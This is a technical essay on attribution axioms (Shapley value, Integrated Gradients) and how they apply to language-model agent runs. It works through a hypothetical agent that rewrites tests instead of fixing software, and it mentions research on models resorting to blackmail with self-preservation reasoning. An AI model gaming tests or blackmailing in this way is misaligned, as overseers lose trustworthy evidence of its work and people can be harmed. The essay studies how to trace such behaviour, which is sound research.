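# Axioms for attributing temporally extended model behaviour

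## Attribution, its axioms, and a small agent to test them on

In machine learning, an attribution is a list of numbers that divides responsibility for a model's output among the parts of its input. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution gives each item on the form, such as the applicant's income or the length of their credit history, a number for how much it contributed to the decision. Developers use attributions to debug models, and doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis.

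Dozens of methods for computing attributions exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the inputs. No independent record exists of how much each input contributed, so nobody can check which explanation is right. It is also hard to evaluate the methods experimentally. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found that no test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from artefacts of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any sensible division of responsibility ought to have, stated exactly enough that one can prove whether a given method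 has them.

Economists and computer scientists wrote these axioms for a fixed function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. A language model working through a long task, by contrast, writes pages of reasoning, runs programs, reads the results and acts on them, with some randomness at every step. Someone who finds that the model cheated wants to know which of its instructions or earlier steps led to the cheating. It is unclear whether the axioms are the right conditions to place on the answer, or what some of them would mean in this setting.

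### Score, players and baseline

An attribution divides a single number, called the score. The score might be the probability of 0.9 given to a diagnosis, since the diagnosis itself can't be split into numerical shares. The parts that may receive a share are called players, a term from game theory, and they might be pixels, words, or the boxes on a form. An attribution also needs a baseline, a reference case that represents the players' absence. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For image models, they use a black image.

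The shares depend on the baseline, sometimes completely. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, a standard method gives each variable a share of 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the same method gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Both results are correct because each measures the change from a different baseline.

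An everyday example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows why attribution needs a careful method. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The score is spending, the players are the three factors, and the baseline is the earlier quarter. An obvious way to divide the rise of 86 is to multiply each factor's change by the rate at which spending responds to that factor when all three factors are at their final values. This gives 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual rise.

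### The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value avoids this by adding the players one at a time. Each player's arrival changes the score by some amount, its marginal contribution, which depends on who is already there. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders of arrival. Suppose there are $n$ players, and write $v(S)$ for the score when only the players in the group $S$ are present. Player $i$ then receives

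$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S} w_S\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w_S=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the group $S$. The weight $w_S$ is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Player $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any of the $n$ positions, and the binomial coefficient counts the groups of the same size as $S$ that could have arrived first.

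In the spending example, a factor that has not yet "arrived" keeps last quarter's value. The amount rises by 1, so its marginal contribution is the price times the exchange rate at the moment it arrives. That is 1 if the amount comes first, 12 if only the price has changed, 1.5 if only the exchange rate has, and 18 if the amount comes last. With three players, the weights on these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the amount's share is about 8.6. The same calculation gives 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

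Filling in the baseline value for an absent player is only one way to define $v(S)$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this method Baseline Shapley and compares it with several other methods also called Shapley values. Computing any of them exactly takes $2^n$ evaluations of the score, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about twenty players, so in practice people average over a limited sample of orders.

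Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves all the players at once. It slides the whole input in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and at each point records how fast the score is responding to each player:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled. For the amount bought, the integral is $\int_0^1(1+11\alpha)(1+0.5\alpha)\,d\alpha$, again about 8.6. The two approaches agree here because, as Sun and Sundararajan proved, they coincide on functions that are sums of products of variables. They can differ on other functions, and researchers also disagree about which path from baseline to input a method should follow.

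Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also differ in practice. Integrated Gradients needs a score that changes smoothly as the input changes, but a sentence in a prompt is either present or absent. People who apply the method to language models therefore work with embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) inside the model. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gradually changes these vectors from all zeros to their actual values. The Shapley value can be computed directly by including or removing sentences.

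### The axioms

Six axioms recur throughout the literature. In exact form, each with a small example:

- *Completeness*: the shares sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. In the spending example they must total 86.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one player and their scores differ, that player gets a non-zero share. For $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the score goes from 0 to 1, so $x$ must get something, although the gradient at 2 is zero.
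- *Dummy*: if changing a player never changes the score, whatever values the other players take, that player gets a zero share. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2$, the share of $x_2$ is zero.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two players never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal shares. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, each gets 1.
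- *Linearity*: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each player's share of it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares of the two. A product's share of total cost is its share of the labour cost plus its share of the cost of materials.
- *Implementation invariance*: if two models return the same score for every input, they get the same attributions. One network computes $2x$ by a single multiplication and another computes $x+x$; the share of $x$ is the same in both.

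These axioms go by several names. Completeness is called efficiency in game theory and budget balance in cost sharing. Dummy is also called null player. The 2017 paper calls it sensitivity (b) and uses sensitivity (a) for the property listed above as sensitivity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) calls the dummy axiom just "sensitivity", which is close to the reverse of what a reader of the 2017 paper would expect, because sensitivity (a) rules out certain zero shares, while dummy rules out certain non-zero ones.

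Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger version of sensitivity. This is true if unchanged players also receive zero attribution, because when only one player has changed, that player must then receive the whole difference. Completeness alone does not guarantee this, since a method could assign the whole difference to an unchanged player. Integrated Gradients cannot do so, because the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero for any unchanged player.

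The reasons people give for the axioms vary in strength. Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of how the problem is framed, since the task is to apportion the entire difference. They defend linearity on the ground that an attribution forces a complicated function into the form of a sum, so a method should at least preserve any part of the function that was already a sum. Their only defence of symmetry is that it is "a natural requirement with obvious justification". The 2017 paper gives a more practical defence of implementation invariance. Training can end at different internal settings that compute the same function, and it would be odd for responsibility to depend on which of them it reached.

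Whether an attribution satisfies an axiom can depend on which function the axiom is applied to. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features, and it ignored seven of them. A popular version of the Shapley value still gave those seven non-zero shares. This version defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output over patients who match the patient being explained on the features in $S$, so a feature the model ignores can still change $v(S)$ by helping to pick out patients with unusual outputs. The shares satisfied the dummy axiom for $v$, as Shapley's theory guarantees, but not for the model, which they were meant to explain.

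Taimeskhanov and Garreau criticise the list of axioms even for fixed functions. They proved that, for smooth functions, any method with completeness, dummy and linearity gives each player the gradient times its change from the baseline, plus a remainder. With a further stability condition, the size of the remainder is limited by how sharply the function curves. They conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive, because they push every method towards a rule with known faults, and they keep only linearity. But the result constrains methods most where the function is nearly straight, and gradient times change is a good answer there. Where the function curves a lot, the remainder can be large, and methods that satisfy all the axioms can differ widely.

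### From voting blocs and telephone bills to neural networks

The axiomatic approach began with Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper "A value for n-person games", on what a player can expect to gain from taking part in a cooperative game. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, Shapley had three axioms (efficiency, symmetry and additivity), and exactly one rule satisfies them all. His efficiency axiom required more than the modern axiom of the same name. If players outside some group $T$ never alter what any coalition can earn, the shares inside $T$ must add up to what $T$ earns. When $T$ is the set of all players, the shares therefore add up to what everyone earns together. Leaving one useless player out of $T$ doesn't change that total, so that player's share is zero. Later authors usually split the axiom into completeness and dummy.

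Shapley's formula adds whole players one by one, which is awkward when there are very many and each is tiny. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) repeats the standard example of a company with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. Aumann and Shapley extended the value to such games in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) and worked out the full theory in their 1974 book. If the ocean arrives in random order, then by the time a fraction $t$ of it has arrived, those present are an almost perfect miniature of the whole. A small player's expected contribution is therefore its effect on a miniature of size $t$, averaged over all $t$ from 0 to 1. That average is an integral along the straight line from nobody to everybody, which is where the straight line in Integrated Gradients comes from.

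The theory was first applied in 1978, when Billera, Heath and Raanan used it to set telephone rates that would share the cost of the service fairly among its users, according to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988). Samet and Tauman report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982) that Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal billing. Economists then rewrote the axioms in terms of costs and prices instead of games. In a 1982 note, *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties of this kind. Samet and Tauman illustrate their axioms with simple examples. If a red car and a blue car cost the same to make, they should have the same price. If cost divides into labour and raw materials, the price should divide in the same way. A price should not depend on whether output is measured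 in kilograms or in tons.

In cost sharing, the dummy axiom expresses the view that nobody should pay for a cost they did not cause. Sun and Sundararajan describe the axiom as the bedrock of the theory of full responsibility. People do not always want costs divided this way. For example, a letter to a remote farm usually needs the same stamp as a letter across town, even though it costs more to deliver.

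Turning cost sharing into attribution took only small changes. Cost sharing starts from zero output, whereas Sun and Sundararajan let the variables move between any two points, so that last quarter can serve as the starting point. They also allowed negative shares, which make no sense on a bill, because a factor can pull the score down. Six years later Sundararajan and colleagues applied the straight-line method to deep networks. They relied on Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) for their claim that only methods of this general family satisfy the axioms. Implementation invariance was the one axiom with no counterpart in economics, where a cost function is just a function and nobody had needed to say that its inner workings were irrelevant.

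### What changes when the behaviour is a trajectory

Sun and Sundararajan are explicit about the conditions under which they work: the function is deterministic, and the initial and final values are known exactly. A language model that generates text meets neither condition in any simple way. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is a product of these steps,

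$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\;P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\cdots\;P(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

As Nguyen emphasises, each generated token is an output of the model at one step and an input to it at every later step.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of what it writes takes effect outside the text, such as by opening a file, running a program or sending a message. The environment's response is added to the text that the model reads next, which makes the environment a further party to consider in attribution. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every token, every action and the environment's responses. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a common format for these records, which include the user's instructions and the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observations and memory. Any of these could receive a share of the attribution.

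A model run twice on the same prompt may do two different things, which violates the assumption of a fixed function. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out the consequences for the Shapley value. As players arrive in turn, each intermediate score is added once as the result of one arrival and subtracted once as the starting point for the next. These terms cancel, so the shares sum to the last score minus the first, as completeness requires. If the analyst reruns the model for each term, the two copies of an intermediate score may differ, and the sum is no longer exact. *llmSHAP* restores the exact sum by storing one result for each group of players and reusing it. The shares then describe one particular set of draws, and a second analysis with new draws could give different shares. Another remedy is to use the probability of an outcome over all possible runs as the score.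 That probability is fixed for every prompt, though for a real agent one can only estimate it.

The assumption of a fixed set of features also fails. A loan form has the same boxes whether the bank approves or rejects the loan, but the parts of a trajectory depend on one another for their existence. For example, an error message is in the record only because the agent ran the program that produced it. If an early step is removed, the later steps may never occur, so "the score when only these players are present" can lack a clear meaning.

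Finally, a trajectory has an output at each step, whereas a classifier has only one. An analyst can score the last action, the chance of some kind of outcome, or the exact text of the run, and must choose one of these before any axiom applies.

In some settings researchers can avoid these problems. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann-Shapley integral to give each agent in a large population a share of the score at each time step, and verifies that efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity hold. The proofs work because the score at each time step is a fixed function of the agents' features at that step. The axioms hold at each step separately, and linearity lets one add up the shares over agents or over time. The formula leaves out how an agent's state at one step helped to bring about later states, which is most of what one would want to know about a single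 agent's run.

### The running example

An agent with three steps and two passages in its prompt is enough to show where the axioms have problems, and it is small enough to analyse with exact arithmetic. The agent's job is to make a piece of software pass its tests. Passage A stresses a deadline, and passage B mentions that the tests can be edited. The agent cheats if it rewrites the tests instead of repairing the software.

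At step 1 the agent inspects the test file with probability 0.8 if passage B is in the prompt and 0.2 if it is not. At step 2 the environment responds, and the file is unlocked with probability 0.5, whatever the prompt contains. At step 3 the agent can cheat only if it has inspected the file and the file is unlocked. It then cheats with probability 0.75 if passage A is in the prompt and 0.25 if it is not. The chance of cheating is the product of the three probabilities.

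| Passages in the prompt | Agent inspects | File is unlocked | Agent then cheats | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| B only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

Each passage affects the agent at only one point. Passage B affects whether the agent looks at the test file, and passage A affects what it does once it finds an unlocked file. A coin toss in the environment comes between these two points.

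In the run to be explained, both passages were in the prompt and the agent cheated. Under the rules, the agent can cheat only if it inspects the file and finds it unlocked, so both must have happened in this run. With the same prompt, the agent cheats in 30 per cent of runs. In 20 per cent it never inspects the file, in 40 per cent it inspects the file and finds it locked, and in 10 per cent it finds the file unlocked but leaves the tests alone.

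The two passages are natural players, and a prompt with neither of them is a natural baseline. But the agent's inspection, which passage B influenced, also contributed to what happened. So did the unlocked file, though neither the prompt nor the agent caused it to be unlocked. The score could be either the 0.3 probability of cheating given the prompt or the cheating that actually occurred in this run.

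## What exactly is being explained

A person who asks why the agent cheated could be asking any of four questions. Why did it rewrite the tests at step 3, given the transcript up to that point? Why did it produce this whole sequence of text and actions from this prompt? Why was some form of cheating likely? And why did it cheat in this run, when it doesn't cheat in seven out of ten runs from the same prompt?

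The answers can differ a great deal. Passage B, which mentions that the agent can edit the tests, has no influence at step 3 because the agent has already found the file by then, so an attribution for that step alone gives the passage zero. Yet adding passage B quadruples the overall chance of cheating. Someone who mistook the zero for the passage's overall effect would leave the more harmful of the two passages in the prompt.

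### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that every attribution for a language model should state which question it answers, and calls this statement an Attribution Contract. It has five elements:

- the *score*, the number that the method divides;
- the *conditioning*, meaning whatever stays fixed at its actual value and cannot receive a share;
- the *output* to explain, such as one token or a whole answer;
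- the *process* by which the model generates text;
- the *eligible features*, which are the players.

Nguyen describes three contracts for models that generate text from left to right. Local next-token attribution divides the log-probability of one token among the parts of the prompt and the model's own earlier tokens. Prompt-conditioned attribution divides the same score among the parts of the prompt only, with the earlier generated tokens held fixed. Span-level attribution divides the log-probability of a whole stretch of generated text among the parts of the prompt, with that text held fixed.

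Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Under the local contract, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", since those words make an adjective likely. If the French words are held fixed, most of the credit goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but only the second shows where the meaning of "noir" came from.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating the share of attribution given to the model's own earlier tokens as if it answered a question about the prompt. For example, when a summary contains an invented fact, a local attribution may put most of the weight on the preceding words of the summary and little on the source document. A developer might then conclude that the document played no part and start adjusting how the model generates text. But the document may have prompted those preceding words. To find out, the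 developer has to hold the summary fixed up to the invented fact and attribute only to the document.

To test how much the choice of contract matters, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a small open model, on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. Under the local contract, the model's own tokens received 29 per cent of the attribution, measured by absolute value, while the question received 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, mostly the marker that opens the text, which carries no content. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the local one, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

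The choice of score mattered as much. For the same output token, Nguyen compared attributions for the probability, its logarithm and the logit, which is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability. The rank correlations between the attributions were 0.62 for logit and probability, 0.57 for logit and log-probability, and 0.47 for probability and log-probability. The last figure is the most surprising, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, but Integrated Gradients adds up rates of change along a path, and those differ between the two.

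Nguyen tested one attribution method on short answers from one model, which always output its most likely token. In a long agent run, the generated text can be many times longer than the prompt, which creates far more opportunities for the fallacy, but Nguyen did not measure that case.

All three contracts start from the text the model actually produced, and they cover the questions about one step and about the whole text. An explanation of why cheating was likely has to use the chance of an outcome over many possible runs as its score. The random draws have to be held fixed to explain why it happened in this run. These two explanations need different procedures.

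### Rescoring

Rescoring changes the prompt but keeps the recorded text, so the model generates nothing new. The analyst removes a passage from the prompt, runs the model on the shortened prompt followed by the recorded text, and reads off the probability of each recorded token. The new score is the product of these probabilities, or the sum of their logarithms. In an agent's run, the score includes only the tokens the model wrote, since the environment supplied the rest.

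With both passages in the prompt, the agent's choice to inspect had probability 0.8 and its later choice to cheat had probability 0.75. Removing passage B lowers only the first probability, to 0.2, so the log-probability of the two choices together falls by $\log 4\approx 1.39$. Removing passage A lowers only the second, to 0.25, and the log-probability falls by $\log 3\approx 1.10$. Because the log-probability is a sum over steps, rescoring also shows that the whole effect of B is at step 1 and that of A is at step 3.

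Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, build a method entirely on such probabilities. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the score of the prompt token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{-\mu})},$$

where $p_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with that token unknown. The token is not deleted. The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could stand in that position, weighted by how probable each one is given the rest of the prompt, which Bayes' rule supplies. The method needs only the model's output probabilities and no access to its internals.

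A negative score means that some other token would have made the response more likely. Shilpika and colleagues found one when a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with the word "Passage". The model's probabilities favoured "Sentence" in that position. When they made the substitution and ran the model again, it gave a coherent answer. But the second run generated a new answer instead of rescoring the original one, and Nguyen points out that these two operations belong to different contracts.

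Rescoring explains the exact wording of the recorded text, but people often want to explain only what the agent did. Suppose the prompt also tells the agent to write in French. Without that instruction, the recorded French text would be almost impossible, so the instruction would get an enormous share, even if the agent would have cheated just as often in English. Over thousands of tokens, such effects on wording can outweigh the effect on conduct. Rescoring also works poorly when a step is removed. If the agent never inspected the file, the recorded text in which it finds the file unlocked makes no sense, and the probability of that text is not useful.

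### Resampling

In resampling, the analyst keeps the run up to some point, changes the next step, and generates many rollouts from there with new random draws for both the model and the environment. The share of rollouts that end in the outcome estimates its probability after the change. The analyst compares this estimate with one from a second set of rollouts that keeps the original step.

If the agent inspects the file, it then cheats with probability $0.5\times0.75=0.375$. If it does not inspect, it can't cheat. Resampling therefore gives the inspection an effect of 0.375.

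Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply this to sentences in a model's reasoning. For each sentence, they generate 100 rollouts that keep it and 100 that start just before it, then compare the two distributions of final answers. The model may write the same sentence again, which can hide some of the sentence's effect. In the example, an agent that redraws step 1 chooses to inspect again in 80 per cent of cases, so the chance of cheating falls only from 0.375 to 0.3. Whether to compare a step with the average action or with a named alternative is a choice of baseline.

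Removed content can also come back later. Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore count how many times they must resample before a sentence's content disappears for good, and measure the sentence's effect only when that content is fully absent. In scenarios where a model can resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so, even though these sentences look like an obvious motive to a reader of the transcript.

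A resampling effect is easy to misread when it is measured against the recorded run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples a step and everything after it, then measures the shift from the recorded outcome. In the example the agent cheated, so the observed score is 1. Resampling from step 1 gives 0.3, a drop of 0.7. If the agent had begun with a greeting that influenced nothing, resampling the greeting would also produce a drop of 0.7, because all the later steps would be resampled too.

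Shah recognises this problem and looks instead for the point of commitment, the last step at which a redraw still makes a detectable difference. Here it is step 3, where a redraw prevents the cheating a quarter of the time. This rule finds the last chance to avoid the outcome, which may not be the step that contributed most to it. The greeting gets 0.7 because the calculation subtracts an average over many runs from the result of a single run. If both terms are averages over rollouts, the chance of cheating is 0.3 whether the agent keeps the greeting or redraws it, so the effect is zero.

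The attribution also depends on whether the analyst changes the world or only the agent's record of it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes the direct effect of what an agent reads at some moment from the total effect of an event. Deleting passage B just before step 3 measures the direct effect. The agent has already inspected the file by then, so the chance of cheating does not change. Deleting the passage before step 1 measures the total effect, and the chance falls from 0.3 to 0.075.

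### Replay

Resampling gives the inspection an effect of 0.375 whether the agent then found the file locked or unlocked. That is the right number for someone deciding whether to block access to test files, but it is less helpful to an investigator who already knows that the file was unlocked and that the agent rewrote the tests.

Replay changes one thing and reruns everything else with the random draws of the original run. If the agent inspects, the file is again unlocked and the agent again cheats, so the score is 1. The score is 0 if it does not inspect, so the effect of inspecting is 1. In a run where the file was locked, the same inspection would have an effect of 0.

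The two procedures are consistent with each other. The replay effect is 1 in 37.5 per cent of the runs in which the agent inspects and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.375. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove more generally that an average effect splits exactly into effects on individual runs. They wanted to find the patients for whom a different treatment policy would have mattered most, and an overall average does not identify them.

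Replay is hard to get right in practice because the random draws are easy to lose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each one several times. In all 24 states they tested, the restored copies matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Once that was restored too, every state matched the original. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so the test shows that the environment can diverge, but not how much a real agent would react.

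Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs reproduced. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference was in printed text, such as the expiry details of login tokens. When only database changes and test results were compared, 66 runs reproduced with the declared settings and 70 with the resets. In one case, two reconstructions matched on all of these checks, but an identical password reset request then wrote different data in each because their random number generators were at different points.

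An analyst can tolerate such differences when only the distribution of outcomes matters, provided the restored environment behaves the same way on average, but not when making a claim about one particular run.

The model's own sampling is a further obstacle. Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should always pick the most likely token, because the order of arithmetic operations depends on how the provider groups requests. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

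### Replaying a model's random choices

Repeating an unchanged run only requires good records. Changing the prompt changes the model's probabilities, so it is less clear what "the same random draw" would have selected.

A structural causal model writes each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a separate noise variable, so all the randomness is in the noise. To answer a counterfactual question with such a model, one works out which noise values fit the observed run, makes the change, and recomputes the result with the same noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress that this differs from an ordinary intervention, which samples a new text independently of the original.

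Both they and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a construction called Gumbel-max. If $D_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $i$, the model picks

$$T_i=\arg\max_t\,\{\log D_{i,t}+U_{i,t}\},$$

where each $U_{i,t}$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The token with the highest total wins, and with this kind of noise each token wins with exactly its proper probability. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each position and use it again after the change. Ravfogel and colleagues start from finished text and infer which noise values could have produced it.

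Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story about Captain Lyra, who seeks a golden island and ends up with nothing. They changed her name to Maeve. With fresh noise, the story diverged within a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the text diverged early in the one after that, and Maeve's version ended happily, with her lost love restored. Across 4,000 such edits to answers from two models, texts generated with the original noise were consistently closer to the originals.

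The drift limits what replay can do for long runs. The stored noise is tied to a position in the text, so after the two versions diverge, the noise for the thousandth token may apply to a comma in one and to the choice of a command in the other. The calculation is still correct, but "the same luck" no longer means most of what it ordinarily does.

What a model would have done after a different action can also depend on how its sampler is built. Suppose the sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random point lands. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four options whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. The sampler picks option 2, so the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. A different action would have made the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The same point would then have landed in option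 3 if the options were laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but in option 4 if the order were 1, 2, 4, 3. Both samplers produce every option with the right frequency, before and after the change, so no amount of frequency data can determine which option would have been picked.

Oberst and Sontag find the switch to option 3 especially odd, since that option became less likely while option 2 did not. They rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability, which lets the result change from the observed option to another only if the other has become more likely relative to the observed one. Gumbel-max satisfies this condition. But the condition is an assumption, and Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, show that it can permit results it should exclude, such as a patient doing worse because of a treatment known never to harm. They prefer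 to compute the range of answers over all the causal models that fit. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), however, these ranges widen quickly over many steps and can become too wide to use.

The environment raises the same issue as the model. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated case of sepsis in which treatment failed after a clinician followed an AI's advice. The paper estimates that treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had chosen differently at step 10. That figure depends on an assumption about the noise, which the data can't test because the assumption is compatible with any set of outcome probabilities.

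The running example is small enough to compute the whole range. In the observed run the agent inspected the file, which had a probability of 0.8 with passage B and would have had a probability of 0.2 without it. Suppose the agent inspects whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the relevant probability. The number in this run was below 0.8, and a quarter of such numbers are also below 0.2, so the agent would still have inspected without passage B with probability 0.25. Gumbel-max gives the same figure. But a sampler could also inspect on numbers below 0.8 when passage B is present and on numbers above 0.8 when it is absent. Both probabilities would still be correct, but the agent would never have inspected in this run without passage B. The effect of passage B on this run is therefore between 0.75 and 1, depending on the sampler. By the same reasoning, the effect of passage A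 is between 0.67 and 1.

The effect of the inspection itself was exactly 1 under every noise model, because the agent's actual choice needed no reconstruction and the alternative made cheating impossible.

The table collects the effects of removing each passage on its own.

| Question | Score | What stays fixed | Removing A | Removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why rewrite the tests at step 3? | Chance of that action | The record before step 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
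| Why this whole text? | Log-probability of the agent's choices | The recorded text | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Why was cheating likely? | Chance of cheating over all runs | Only the rest of the prompt | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Why did it happen in this run? | Whether this run ends in cheating | The random draws | 0.67 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

Passage A matters more at step 3, and passage B matters more for the whole text and for the overall chance of cheating. For this run the ranges overlap, so ranking the passages requires choosing a noise model.

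A language model's sampler is software, unlike whatever decides a patient's fate, so anyone with the code and the stored random draws can find out what it would have picked. This makes the counterfactual a matter of fact. But for a sampler that lays tokens along a line, the fact depends on the order in which the developers happened to list the vocabulary. Few people who ask why an agent cheated would accept that order as part of the explanation.

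Reusing noise token by token can also preserve an option's label instead of its meaning. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. Replaying the token-level noise to estimate what the agent would have done on meeting a lion raises the probability of "2", but option 2 in the lion's menu is to face the animal. They instead classify each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and carry the noise over at that level, so a cautious choice with the bear makes a cautious choice with the lion more likely. The analyst must choose the categories, and the answer will vary with them.

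### Implementation invariance when the steps are visible

Implementation invariance requires that two models with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which layer-wise relevance propagation fails this requirement. The method passes the output backwards through a network and splits it at each operation, giving each factor half at a multiplication. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24, and a network that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives them shares of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, so the order of multiplication should not affect the attributions. Setting any one input to zero reduces the output by 24 in both networks.

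A second agent for the running example always inspects the test file. If the file is unlocked, the agent cheats with probability 0.05 when neither passage is in the prompt, 0.15 with A only, 0.2 with B only and 0.6 with both. The file is unlocked with probability 0.5, so the overall chances of cheating are 0.025, 0.075, 0.1 and 0.3, the same as for the original agent.

The two agents have the same chance of cheating on every prompt, so the axiom requires the same prompt attribution for both. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom, assigning 0.125 to passage A and 0.15 to passage B for each agent. This is the right result for someone who can edit the prompt and cares only about how often the agent cheats.

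The two agents differ in their steps. In the original agent, passage B affects cheating by making the agent more likely to inspect the test file, and redrawing step 1 lowers the chance of cheating from 0.375 to 0.3. The second agent inspects the file whatever the prompt contains, so redrawing that step changes nothing. A monitor that flagged every inspection would be somewhat useful for the original agent, which inspects less often when the prompt does not mention editing the tests, but it would flag every run of the second agent.

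If the axiom required equal shares for the steps of these two agents, it would rule out the information that an attribution to steps should provide. Each step is an input to everything that follows it, and once a step can receive a share, it is one of the function's arguments. It is therefore more than an implementation detail like the order of multiplication, even when it consists of private reasoning. The axiom is best read as requiring equal attributions for two agents if they have the same score for every setting of *all the players*. These two agents are equivalent when only the passages are players, but not when the steps are players as well.

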